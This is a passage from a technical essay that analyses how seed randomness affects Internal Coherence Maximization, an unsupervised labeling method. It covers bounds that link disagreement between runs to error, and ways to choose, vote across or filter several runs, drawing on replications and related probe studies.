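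Chance could explain part of the difference. If Wen and colleagues had three successful searches on Alpaca and the reproduction had one collapse, then one search in four collapsed overall. A 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate runs from 0.6% to 81%, so the two results don't contradict each other. Other researchers reported similar trouble, which makes a very low rate less plausible unless all of them shared a fault in the code or setup.

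The original results may also average over many searches. The published algorithm requires all the other labels to be in the prompt when it labels an example. The search could not have done this for the whole Alpaca training set, because Wen and colleagues could fit only 160 Alpaca examples into the model's context in many-shot prompts. The training sets for Alpaca, TruthfulQA and GSM8K contain 2,048, 2,560 and 2,560 examples, all multiples of the 256 in the reproduction's batch. The labels for Alpaca therefore probably came from eight separate searches, and those for the other two tasks from ten each.

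If so, combining the searches into one training set would partly hide the variation between them. The average accuracy of eight independent searches varies only about a third as much as the accuracy of one. If one search fell from 75% to 46% and the others stayed the same, the training set's overall accuracy would drop by less than four points. Test accuracy might hardly change, so the small margins in the original paper would be compatible with searches that sometimes fail.

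The limit of 160 examples may also have contributed to the Alpaca collapse, though nobody seems to have tested this. If the official code had the same limit, a batch of 256 would outgrow the prompt before the search finished. How the program handled the labels that no longer fit could then affect the last part of the run, when the collapse may have happened.

The two groups also measured different things, test accuracy in the original paper and label accuracy in the reproduction. On Alpaca, where even a randomly labeled example brings a prompt close to its best performance, a failed search could still yield good test accuracy. This explanation works less well for author gender, where random labels make the model perform worse than it does without examples. Labels that are 60% correct seem unlikely to produce the 79.7% test accuracy in the original paper.

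The groups' results differ even without a search. Wen and colleagues report a zero-shot accuracy of about 65% on author gender, ten points lower than Shrivastava and colleagues found. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect that differences in prompt format explain the gap, but they aren't sure. The original paper gives margins of less than half a point on this task, so a gap this large suggests that details of the setup can matter far more than the seed.

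The failure also limits other comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues had to compare their own, simpler methods with the published ICM figures because they could not rerun the search with a corrected prompt. They also found ICM prohibitively slow: it took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Commenters on their post discussed how demanding a benchmark for such methods should be, but nobody offered a diagnosis or a fix.

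### Checks and other implementations

Wen and colleagues thought their results looked too good to be true, so they reran the experiment several times on different datasets. They also copied the data into a file without labels and ran the algorithm on that. One coauthor independently replicated the findings with a different codebase and the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The replication is the strongest of these checks. A bug in one program is unlikely to appear in another, so the original results are hard to dismiss as a coding error. But the paper gives no accuracies or spread for the replication, and people outside Anthropic can't repeat it without access to the base model. The checks were meant to show that the researchers had not trained on the golden labels by accident, not to measure how often a search fails. The check that used a file without labels may also have missed the leak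 on TruthfulQA if the file kept the answer groupings that the consistency rule uses.

Later work shows that ICM can succeed outside the original experiments. Alizadeh and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the original paper, report good label accuracy on most of their tasks with four models and mention no collapses. They used samples of the full datasets to limit computation. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, which shares one author with the original paper, used the same α and temperature settings. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM's label accuracy for the majority opinions of 13 countries ranged from 72% in Pakistan to 89% in Germany.

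These successes don't establish a low failure rate, since a group whose searches collapse is less likely to publish a paper that relies on them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* also describes repeating the search from several seeds and keeping the highest-scoring labeling, which would leave the weaker runs out of the results. The number of searches is unclear, because the setting "num_seed = 8" could mean eight searches or eight initial labels. The settings for one experiment also list a single fixed seed, which fits the second reading better.

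The same paper reports spread across subsets of the data instead of across seeds. It divides the survey questions into four parts and tests on each in turn. With ICM's labels, accuracy on the four parts was 68.8%, 73.0%, 65.8% and 79.1%, a standard deviation of 5.8 points. Much of this spread comes from the questions themselves, because accuracy with golden labels is high and low on the same parts. The difference between ICM and golden labels has a standard deviation of only 2.2 points. However, each accuracy is an average over 13 countries, so one unusual search would have little effect on it.

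Another experiment in that paper suggests that small changes can greatly affect the results. The researchers fixed one label per search to the correct human answer, ran ICM again and compared three ways of choosing the question. For Nigeria, final label accuracy was 92% when they chose the question whose label was hardest for ICM to predict, 79% when they chose at random and 61% when they chose the question on which a prompted model had the least confidence. The researchers think the first method did best because it finds more informative questions. But they used the same seed throughout, so it's also possible that almost any change to one label can change the search's result. Repeating each method with several seeds would help separate the two explanations.

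*Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, a small reimplementation by the GitHub user mychiffonn, left out the step that repairs contradictions and used a subset of TruthfulQA. Its four runs had accuracies between 56% and 60% on 100 examples. The expected range of four results from a normal distribution is about twice the standard deviation, so these results suggest a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

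The four runs had similar accuracy, but all performed poorly, scoring below the roughly 65% that the project reports for the base model without examples, so similar results across runs don't imply good accuracy. Individual answers could also have varied more than the four-point range in accuracy suggests. mychiffonn used different models from the original paper and notes that the seed now in the code is not the one used for the reported results. These runs are weak evidence about ICM.

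### One hundred runs of a related method

Qiu and colleagues ran the largest experiment, using a version of Gibbs sampling to improve Llama 3.2 1B Instruct's answers to GSM8K problems. The model wrote full solutions instead of choosing True or False, and the experiment used no consistency rules or acceptance tests, so its spread does not estimate ICM's.

For each of 100 seeds, the program drew a new set of 100 questions and ran for 40 rounds. In each round, it kept a share γ of the current answers as examples for the prompt and drew new answers to the remaining questions. With γ = 0.25, average accuracy rose from 24.86% to 35.58%, with a standard error of 0.80. Larger values of γ produced smaller gains.

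A standard error measures the uncertainty of the average, so it shrinks as the number of runs grows. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of runs, here 100, gives the standard deviation of single runs, which is 8 points. If the results are roughly normal, the middle 95% of runs ended between 20% and 51%, and two randomly chosen runs would typically differ by about 8 points.

Part of this spread comes from the questions. If each answer were independently correct with probability 0.356, the number correct out of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.8. Variances add, so the remaining variation has a standard deviation of √(8.0² − 4.8²), or about 6.4 points. The table repeats the calculation for each γ and estimates how many runs ended less accurate than they began, again assuming normally distributed results.

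| γ | Average final accuracy | Standard deviation | Due to question sampling | Remainder | Runs ending below their start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 35.6% | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8% |
| 0.45 | 33.6% | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 10% |
| 0.65 | 31.9% | 6.4 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 14% |
| 0.85 | 27.7% | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 35% |

Before the first round, the standard deviation was 4.8 points. Question sampling alone would produce 4.3, and subtracting the variances leaves about 2 points, so most of the 6.4 points at γ = 0.25 developed during the run. This is probably because answers from the same run share examples. A good or bad example affects many answers at once, so the answers are no longer independent. Some question sets may also supply better examples than others. Since every seed came with new questions, the experiment can't separate that effect from the randomness of the search. Running several seeds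 on the same 100 questions would separate them.

### Peaks that only golden labels reveal

Runs often improved and then got worse. With γ = 0.25, the peak accuracy of each run averaged 45.90%, about ten percentage points above the average final accuracy. Qiu and colleagues needed the golden answers to find these peaks, so a user without those answers could not have known to stop there.

Measuring the runs' losses from their peaks also exaggerates them. If a run's accuracy only fluctuated around a constant level, independently in each round and with a standard deviation of four points, the highest of 41 measurements would be almost nine points above that level on average. Some of the gap between peak and final accuracy therefore probably comes from picking the highest of many noisy measurements.

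The timing of the peaks also varied widely. They came at round 19.6 on average, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement happens in about the first 20 rounds. But the standard error of 1.6 rounds implies a standard deviation of 16. Peaks spread evenly over the whole run would have a standard deviation of only about 12, so many must have come near the beginning or the end, and few may have come near the average.

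### Anchoring the search

These results come from a modified sampler. In preliminary runs, Qiu and colleagues drew new answers using only the current examples. Those runs sometimes collapsed, and their results varied much more between seeds. The researchers suspect that the earlier sampler settled too soon on a narrow set of coherent but inaccurate answers and amplified errors from the first rounds.

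Their remedy was to anchor the sampler to its starting point. They drew each new answer from an equal mixture of two distributions:

½ · P(answer | current examples) + ½ · P(answer | initial context)

On average, half of the new answers come from a prompt that the run's later mistakes cannot affect. Qiu and colleagues compare this to a common training penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. They report fewer collapses and more consistent runs.

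The toy model with concepts A and B shows why this can help. When every label follows B, an ordinary Gibbs sampler with β = 1 switches a label to A with probability 0.1. With no other labels in the prompt, the model gives A a probability of 0.71. Anchoring to that empty prompt raises the chance of a switch to ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.71, or about 0.41, so the sampler leaves B much sooner.

If the model initially preferred B, anchoring would pull runs toward B just as strongly, so they would agree more often but on the wrong concept. Anchoring can also limit the accuracy of a successful run, because half of its answers still come from the initial context. If those answers stayed at the starting accuracy of about 25%, the answers drawn with the current examples must have been about 46% correct to give the final average of 35.6%.

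## What disagreement between runs reveals about errors

A user without golden labels can still run ICM twice and compare the two labelings. The comparison takes no further passes through the model. Any disagreement proves that at least one labeling contains an error, but agreement does not rule out errors.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement between two labelings is the share of examples that have the same label in both. Qiu and colleagues define accuracy the same way, with the true labels as one of the two labelings.

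Raw agreement is misleading when one run has the opposite polarity. If two labelings agree on only 10% of a set of True/False statements, swapping True and False throughout one of them raises the agreement to 90%. The two runs therefore divided the statements in nearly the same way but gave the groups opposite names. To allow for this, agreement can be measured as the larger of a and 1 − a, where a is the raw agreement. This measure can't fall below 50%, and it would average about 52.5% for two random labelings of 256 examples.

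Canavan and colleagues use the same idea to combine up to 256 probes. A probe that agrees with the current ensemble on half the examples or fewer gets a weight of −1, which reverses its answers. This lines the probes up with one another, but it doesn't determine which side means True.

Constant labelings cause a different problem. Two runs that both label everything False agree perfectly, and their agreement says nothing about the examples. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the two labelings use True for shares p and q of the examples, then

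c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. When both labelings are half True, chance agreement c is 0.5, so 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.8 and 10% gives −0.8. When one labeling is constant and the other is not, kappa is 0. For two identical constant labelings, the formula gives 0/0, so kappa is undefined.

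Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two runs each flag 10 of 1,000 command sequences as malicious. They agree on 99.6% of the labels if they flag eight of the same sequences, and on 98% even if they flag none of the same ones. Kappa is 0.80 in the first case and −0.01 in the second.

Consistency rules also affect how much evidence a given agreement rate provides. If paired statements must have opposite labels, 256 statements involve only 128 separate decisions. Two unrelated labelings would then agree on about 41% to 59% of statements in 95% of cases, so small departures from 50% are not worth interpreting.

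### Why disagreement proves error

When two runs give a statement different labels and only two labels exist, exactly one run is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the runs' error rates, b the share of examples on which both are wrong, and d the share on which they disagree. The disagreements are the examples that only the first run gets wrong plus those that only the second gets wrong:

d = (e₁ − b) + (e₂ − b) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

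Since b is never negative,

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive the same relation in terms of agreement. It follows that if two runs disagree on a fraction d of the labels, at least one of them has an error rate of d/2 or more. For example, two runs that disagree on 30% of the labels can't both be more than 85% accurate.

The bound holds for any model, search and seeds, as long as every example has a correct label. The political opinions that Canavan and colleagues mixed with math problems have no correct label, so a disagreement between runs on them would show that the labels are unstable, but neither label would be an error. With more than two possible labels, both runs can be wrong where they disagree, in which case the equation fails but the inequality still holds.

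A polarity flip counts as error here. If two labelings agree on 10% of examples, their error rates add up to at least 90%, so at least one labeling is wrong on 45% or more. Flipping one of them lowers the bound on the sum to 10%, but comparing them doesn't show which one to flip.

More than two runs can give a tighter bound. If seven of ten runs label a statement True and three label it False, at least three runs are wrong. Averaging the minority's share of the runs over all examples gives a minimum for the runs' average error rate. This minimum is never lower than half their average pairwise disagreement.

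A single labeling can also contain proof of error. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) uses the fact that predictions that break a logical constraint must include at least one mistake. For example, if a run marks two different answers to a math problem True, at least one of those labels is wrong. But ICM repairs such contradictions during the search, so a finished labeling may contain few of them even if the repaired labels are wrong.

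### Why agreement proves so little

Agreement between runs sets no useful upper limit on error, because both runs could be wrong on every example where they agree. If two runs produce identical labels, those labels could be all right or all wrong.

If two runs are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of examples and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Only 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong.

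Now suppose two runs with the same 90% accuracy agree on 95% of examples. The equation gives b = (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.05)/2 = 0.075, so both runs are wrong on the same 7.5% of examples, which is three quarters of each run's errors. This pair looks more reliable than the first but is equally accurate, and its runs agree more often because they share more errors.

A user who sees 95% agreement doesn't know the accuracy either. All of these pairs, in which the two runs are equally accurate, would look the same:

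| Accuracy of each run | Examples both runs get wrong | Errors among the agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 7.5% | 7.9% |
| 70% | 27.5% | 28.9% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 50% |

A second run is still useful for exposing a failure that doesn't happen every time. The share of examples on which two labelings disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies. Shrivastava and colleagues' failed Alpaca search ended at about 46% label accuracy. If another search on the same batch had finished at 75%, the two labelings would have differed on at least 29% of the examples, and a user could have seen that something was wrong without golden labels.

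### Estimating error from disagreement

Under stronger assumptions, disagreement can estimate the error rate as well as bound it. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers on the same labeled data with different seeds, then compared their predictions on new images. Two classifiers with the same error rate could have a disagreement rate anywhere from zero to twice that error rate, but the measured disagreement was close to the error rate. When the classifiers were trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and differed only in their initial weights, the average test error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%.

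Jiang and colleagues prove that if the collection of runs is calibrated, the disagreement rate between two runs on average equals the error rate of a single run. For True/False labels, calibration means that among examples that a share q of runs labels True, a share q really are True. Two randomly chosen runs disagree on such an example with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that the example is True and a randomly chosen run labels it False is q(1 − q). The reverse is equally likely, so the run's total probability of error is also 2q(1 − q). If 80% of runs choose True, for instance, both rates are 32%.

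The calibration assumption is very demanding when all the runs agree, because it requires every example they all label True to be True. This may not hold when the runs share one language model and one salient wrong concept. For example, if every run on LIAR labeled statements by political stance, the estimated error would be near zero, although about half the labels would be wrong.

The toy model with concepts A and B shows a milder failure. In its second version, seven runs in eight end at A and the rest at B, and the two concepts give different labels to every example. The average disagreement between two runs is 2 × 7/8 × 1/8, or 22%. The average error is 12.5% if A is the truth and 87.5% if B is. Disagreement is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which concept is true. A user who made only two runs would observe a disagreement of either 0% or 100%, not 22%.

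Some evidence suggests that disagreement can still estimate error when runs share a pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues also took networks pretrained on a large image collection, then trained and tested them on photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Disagreement roughly matched error in all but three combinations of training and test style, although the researchers had expected pretraining to make the networks rely on similar features and so disagree too rarely. However, these networks learned the task from correct labels after pretraining. In ICM the pretrained model supplies the labels, and nothing corrects it if it relies on the wrong feature.

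Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular, because checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, which could be used to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this too, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption on data similar to the training data. Kirsch and Gal find that calibration gets worse as runs disagree more, even on such data, so the estimate is least dependable when it would be most useful. They also show that the expected disagreement equals the error rate one would calculate by taking the confidence of the runs' combined predictions at face value, so using it as an estimate means trusting that confidence.

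### Three labelings with independent errors

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell replace calibration with a different assumption. If two labelings make independent errors, then b = e₁e₂, and the relation between agreement and error becomes

2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

where a₁₂ is the agreement between labelings 1 and 2. Three labelings give three such equations with three unknown error rates, so

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

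If every pair agrees on 82% of examples, the right side is 0.64. 1 − 2e₁ is then either 0.8 or −0.8, so the error rate is either 10% or 90%. The second solution is the polarity flip of the first. Platanios and colleagues exclude it by assuming that every classifier is better than chance, but a user of ICM can't check that assumption.

The assumption that runs make errors independently is a bigger problem. If three runs are each 90% accurate and every pair agrees on 95% of examples, the formula gives an error rate of 2.6%, about a quarter of the true rate. It would give the same estimate if the runs were 50% accurate and agreed equally often.

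Even classifiers built to use different evidence do not make independent errors. Platanios and colleagues tested classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers or fruit. One used the adjectives that occur with a phrase, another the verbs, and another the surrounding words. Estimates that assumed independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some fell outside the possible range. To measure dependence, they divided the rate at which two classifiers erred together by the rate expected under independence, then took the ratio's distance from 1. This distance averaged 8.2, while independent errors would give 0. For the two 90% accurate runs with 95% agreement, it is 6.5. ICM runs differ only in their random choices, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be more independent than those of classifiers that use different features.

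*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a way to detect errors that aren't independent. An error rate on a finite dataset is a ratio of whole numbers, so if the formula gives an irrational number, as it does in the example with 95% agreement (because of the √0.9), the errors can't be exactly independent on that dataset. This test doesn't give the correct error rate, and small chance fluctuations would usually trigger it too.

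Platanios and colleagues' better method doesn't assume that errors are strictly independent. Of all the error rates compatible with the observed agreement, it chooses those that make the errors as independent as possible. With four of the noun-phrase classifiers, its estimates were within half a percentage point of the true error rates on average. But it would estimate an error rate of zero for several identical ICM labelings, because if there are no errors, there is no dependence between them.

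### Patterns across many runs

The way several runs disagree can suggest what went wrong, even though agreement between them can't show that a labeling is correct. Three patterns of disagreement are worth looking for, and real runs may show more than one.

Disagreement may be scattered over hard examples. Suppose every run labels 70% of the examples correctly and in effect flips a coin for the other 30%. Each run is then 85% accurate, and any two agree on 85% of the examples. Most examples have a unanimous label, and different runs dissent on different examples among the rest. This is the most favorable case for estimating error from disagreement, because the error rate and the rate of disagreement between two runs are both 15%. But the same pattern of disagreement could appear if the unanimous labels followed the wrong concept.

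Alternatively, the runs may form clusters that consistently agree internally across examples. Two clusters agree on about 50% of examples if their labels reflect unrelated, balanced concepts, and on far fewer if one cluster's labels are the reverse of the other's. Clusters are good evidence that the score has several stable labelings, but the largest cluster isn't necessarily correct.

Finally, a few runs may have collapsed, giving every example the same label. A run that labels everything False agrees with any balanced labeling on about 50% of examples, as would a run that follows an unrelated concept. The two can be distinguished by the share of True labels, which is zero in the collapsed run.

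The following matrix is invented. It shows the raw agreement between five runs on 100 statements, and all its entries could occur together:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Labeled True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | – | 8% | 52% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Run 2 | 8% | – | 46% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Run 3 | 52% | 46% | – | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Run 4 | 50% | 48% | 90% | – | 52% | 48% |
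| Run 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 52% | – | 0% |

Runs 3 and 4 form a cluster with a few scattered differences. Runs 1 and 2 look like opposites, but flipping one brings their agreement to 92%, so they form a second cluster with mixed polarity. Run 5 has collapsed, and its kappa with every other run is 0.

The ten pairwise disagreements add up to 504%. Wherever two runs disagree, at least one is wrong, and each run belongs to four pairs, so the five error rates must add up to at least 504/4 = 126%, an average of about 25% per run. This bound doesn't require golden labels, but the matrix doesn't show which runs made the errors. If run 1 were entirely correct, the accuracies of runs 1 to 5 would equal their agreement with run 1: 100%, 8%, 52%, 50% and 50%. If run 3 were entirely correct, they would be 52%, 46%, 100%, 90% and 50%.

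A small number of runs can miss a cluster or a collapse. If one run in ten ends at a rival concept, 22 runs are needed for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. If every run follows the same wrong concept, adding seeds will not produce a second cluster. Canavan and colleagues warn that this kind of failure can go unnoticed until it has serious consequences. Shrivastava and colleagues raise a related worry about false beliefs that are common and consistent among people. A pretrained model may have absorbed such a belief, and every run could then repeat it.

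### Equal accuracies, different labels

Comparing the labels from different runs is useful even when golden labels exist, because the mean and standard deviation of accuracy describe how many errors the runs make, but not whether they make the same ones.

The same problem arises in research on how seeds affect fine-tuning. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (2023) calls the standard deviation of scores a narrow measure of instability because it can be zero even when models make different predictions on individual examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) therefore measures the spread of scores and the consistency of individual predictions separately.

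*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) distinguishes two ways to measure variability between runs. The usual one averages over the examples to get one score per run, then takes the variance of those scores. The other, per-point stability, takes the variance across runs on each example, then averages over the examples. If a share q of runs labels an example correctly, the variance on that example is q(1 − q), which is half the probability that two runs disagree on it. Per-point variance and average disagreement therefore contain the same information.

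Runs can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many labels. Suppose each run labels each of 256 examples correctly with a probability of 0.9, independently across examples and runs. The standard deviation of label accuracy across runs is then only 1.9 percentage points, because errors on different examples mostly even out. Yet two runs disagree on 18% of the examples on average, or about 46 labels. We therefore can't tell from the small margins that Wen and colleagues report how many labels would change from one search to the next.

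Clusters can be invisible in the accuracy figures too. If the intended concept is balanced and unrelated to either of the two concepts in the invented matrix, all five runs have an accuracy of about 50%. The standard deviation of their accuracies is then close to zero, even though the runs include two different concepts, a polarity flip and a collapse.

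## Choosing and combining runs

Running ICM five times on the same data may produce five different labelings, but training usually requires only one. The user can keep one run, merge the runs, leave out the examples on which they disagree, ask people for a few labels, or switch to a method with less randomness. Each option relies on an assumption that comparing the runs cannot confirm.

### Keeping the run with the highest score

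The obvious choice is the run with the highest U, because the search tries to maximize U and calculating it requires no golden labels. In the toy model with concepts A and B, half of all runs end at A, which has the higher score. With five runs, the probability that at least one ends at A is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%, and the user can identify it by its higher score. If only one run in ten reached the best labeling, a user would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

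Keeping the best-scoring run helps only if the correct labeling scores higher. If the lower-scoring labeling, B, is correct, a single run is right half the time, but the best-scoring of five runs is right only when all five end at B, which happens 3% of the time. Restarts make the search better at maximizing U, even when the labeling that maximizes U is wrong. They can also make collapse more likely. Suppose one run in ten gives every example the same label, and this labeling outscores the correct one, as in the harmlessness example. The best-scoring of five runs is then collapsed 41% of the time, so a user should discard constant labelings before comparing scores.

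Scores are comparable only if they cover the same examples with the same α. U sums log-probabilities, which are never above zero, so a run that left some examples unlabeled scores higher. With an average log-probability of −0.1 and α = 50, 200 labels score −1,000 and 256 labels score −1,280. Dividing by the number of labels doesn't fully correct this, because the missing examples are probably the hard ones. A difference in α can also make a worse labeling score higher. In the toy model, the all-B labeling scores −8 with α = 20, while the better all-A labeling scores −10 with α = 50. Wen and colleagues sometimes lower α when a search is slow, so it is easy to compare scores with different α by mistake. To make the scores comparable, complete labelings are needed from every run, and all the scores must then be recomputed with one program, one α and one prompt order.

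Choosing among restarts by an unsupervised score has a precedent in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained each CCS probe ten times and kept the one with the lowest loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the lowest loss need not indicate the truth. For each question, the loss is

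(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ is the probe's probability that the answer "Yes" is true and p₋ its probability that "No" is true. Take any feature that some questions have and others lack, such as an even number of words. Set p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with the feature, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms are then zero for every question, so the loss is as low as possible, whatever the feature.

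The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, but Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that probes trained from different random seeds can learn different concepts. In one experiment, the prompt described a character, Alice, who answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company. On those texts, almost half of the CCS probes for the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct topic. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

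ICM's score is more demanding, because a labeling gets high mutual predictability only if the language model can learn its pattern from examples. Wen and colleagues present this requirement as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. The requirement rules out arbitrary patterns, but not salient ones like Alice's opinion.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* describes keeping the highest-scoring labeling from several seeds, and its experiment with one fixed human label per search allows a small check of this rule. For three countries, it gives the coherence score and label accuracy under three ways of choosing the question to fix:

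| How the researchers chose the question | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest label for ICM to predict | 125 (90%) | 150 (75%) | 142 (92%) |
| Least confident answer of a prompted model | 112 (83%) | 149 (72%) | 108 (61%) |
| At random | 102 (77%) | 138 (81%) | 99 (79%) |

Each country's results form three pairs, for nine in total. The higher-scoring result was also more accurate in six of them, so the score is informative but unreliable. For Indonesia, the highest-scoring result was 75% accurate and the lowest-scoring was 81% accurate. These scores are positive, which the published formula for U doesn't allow, so scores from different programs may not be comparable.

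In the same experiment, coherence fell and test accuracy rose in all three countries when the researchers added the human labels. The searches without those labels had therefore found labelings with higher coherence but lower accuracy, and a user who chose by coherence would have kept them.

### Voting example by example

A user can also combine the runs by giving each example the label that most runs chose. This requires aligning polarity first, by reversing the labels of any run that agrees with the others on fewer than half of the examples. *Cohort Organized Learning* (2026), which trains randomly initialized classifiers to agree with one another, calls the general task of matching labels across sources the label correspondence problem. Burns and colleagues suggest that conjunctions could in principle show which label means True, presumably because "X and Y" is true less often than X or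 Y alone. With ICM, a user can compare U for the combined labeling and its reverse.

If five runs are each 80% accurate and make independent errors, the majority label is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, voting leaves accuracy at 80%. If they all mislabel the same 15% of examples and their remaining errors are independent, the vote reaches only 85%, although any two runs agree on 91% of the labels.

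ICM runs probably share many errors, since even quite different methods do. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS probes with PCA probes, which don't use logical consistency. In every combination of model and dataset, the two methods gave the same answer more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would have.

Weighting the votes doesn't solve this problem. *Cohort Organized Learning* adapts a standard method by Dawid and Skene. The method starts from the labelers' average prediction, then repeatedly estimates each labeler's reliability against the current consensus. This can reduce the influence of a few poor runs. But if most runs follow the wrong concept, the few that follow the right one will look unreliable.

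When runs follow different concepts, voting effectively chooses one of the concepts. If each run finds the right concept with probability 0.7, a majority vote of five runs finds it 84% of the time. At 0.5, voting doesn't help, and below 0.5 it is less likely than a single run to find the right concept. The table compares voting with selection by score when there are two concepts and every run follows one of them exactly.

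| Runs that find the truth | Majority of five | Highest U of five, if the truth scores higher | Highest U of five, if the rival scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| 70% | 84% | 99.8% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% | 59% |

Voting across runs works when the correct labels are the most common outcome. Selecting the highest-scoring run does much better than voting when the correct labels score highest, and much worse when they don't.

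If no individual run breaks ICM's pairwise rules, a majority vote across the runs won't break them either. For example, if at least three of five runs marked one answer to a math problem True, and at least three marked a different answer True, then at least one run must have marked both True. That run would have broken the rule that two different answers can't both be True.

But voting can produce a labeling that follows no concept. Suppose two runs follow A, two follow B and one follows C, where all three concepts are balanced and unrelated. The combined labeling agrees with each concept on 75% of the examples. Such a mixture may also be poor training data, since Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels worked better than randomly perturbed labels of the same accuracy.

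Consensus clustering avoids the polarity problem without aligning the runs, because reversing a run's labels doesn't change which examples it groups together. *SAGE-Loop* (2026), a system that uses language models to automate machine learning, applies consensus clustering to unlabeled data. For every pair of examples, it calculates the share of runs that put both in the same group. It then divides the examples so that pairs that were usually grouped together stay together. It also excludes any run that puts every example in one group.

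Consensus clustering still mixes concepts if the runs follow different ones. When runs form clusters, it is safer to group them by agreement and vote within each cluster. This gives one candidate labeling per cluster, and the user still has to choose between them.

### Experiments with ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tested whether combining many predictors helps when the most salient concept is wrong, hoping that a less salient one might be right. They used ensembles of 128 or 256 probes rather than ICM runs. The probes pointed either in random directions or along the first principal components of the model's activations.

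Canavan and colleagues set the probes' weights in two ways. One is the consensus rule that reverses any probe that mostly disagrees with the rest. The other uses labels from an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger. It measures how often each probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, and increases the probe's weight exponentially with that rate. A probe that succeeds 90% of the time gets about 55 times the weight of one that succeeds half the time. The team also trained single probes on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the target data and an ordinary supervised loss on the easy task.

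On LIAR, only the ensembles of PCA probes avoided following political stance. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in their blog post that these ensembles did not avoid the competing concept on Civil Comments, the dataset of news-site comments. All the methods, including ensembles and mixed supervision, stayed below 60% on the confidence measure for the mixture of math solutions and political opinions.

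Two refinements also failed on the math problems that included a professor's opinion. Scaling the probes so that their scores varied equally made the ensembles worse. Cluster-Norm, designed to remove salient distractions from the activations, did not noticeably improve CCS or PCA. Canavan and colleagues conclude that ensembles and mixed supervision sometimes help, but that no technique they tested is reliable.

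The success on LIAR may have depended on the variety of the principal components. They are perpendicular by construction, so one may capture factual correctness even if another captures political stance. ICM runs that differ only in their seed have no built-in variety, and if they all label by political stance, no weighting of them can recover factual correctness.

Changing the prompt's wording along with the seed might produce more varied runs. Farquhar and colleagues tried three natural prompts for TruthfulQA, and with Chinchilla the prompt clearly affected the accuracy of the unsupervised probes. They see no principled reason to prefer any one prompt, and voting across several would at least avoid having to pick one.

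### Leaving out disputed examples

Another option is to train only on examples that all the runs label alike. This assumes that errors are concentrated where the runs disagree, since it can't remove errors that every run makes. If five runs all label the same 70% of the examples correctly and guess on the rest, they agree on 72% of the dataset, and 98.7% of those labels are correct. But if the five runs are each 80% accurate and all mislabel the same 15% of examples, as in the earlier case, they agree on 78% of the dataset, and only 81% of those labels are correct.

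Dropping the examples on which runs disagree also biases the training set toward easy examples. In the first case, hard examples make up 30% of the data but less than 3% of what remains. A model trained on the remaining examples would learn almost nothing from hard ones, so its accuracy on those examples would overstate its accuracy on new data, which includes hard examples. On imbalanced data, the runs might agree about harmless command sequences and disagree about suspicious ones, so dropping the disputed sequences could remove nearly every attack.

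Shrivastava and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions for bootstrapping, with equal numbers of True and False labels. This balances the labels but does not preserve the mix of easy and hard examples.

Abstaining makes the most sense for questions that have no right answer, such as the political opinion questions in Canavan and colleagues' mixture. But if every ICM run labeled the liberal answers correct, as bootstrapping did, there would be no disagreement between runs to identify these questions.

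### Using a few trusted labels

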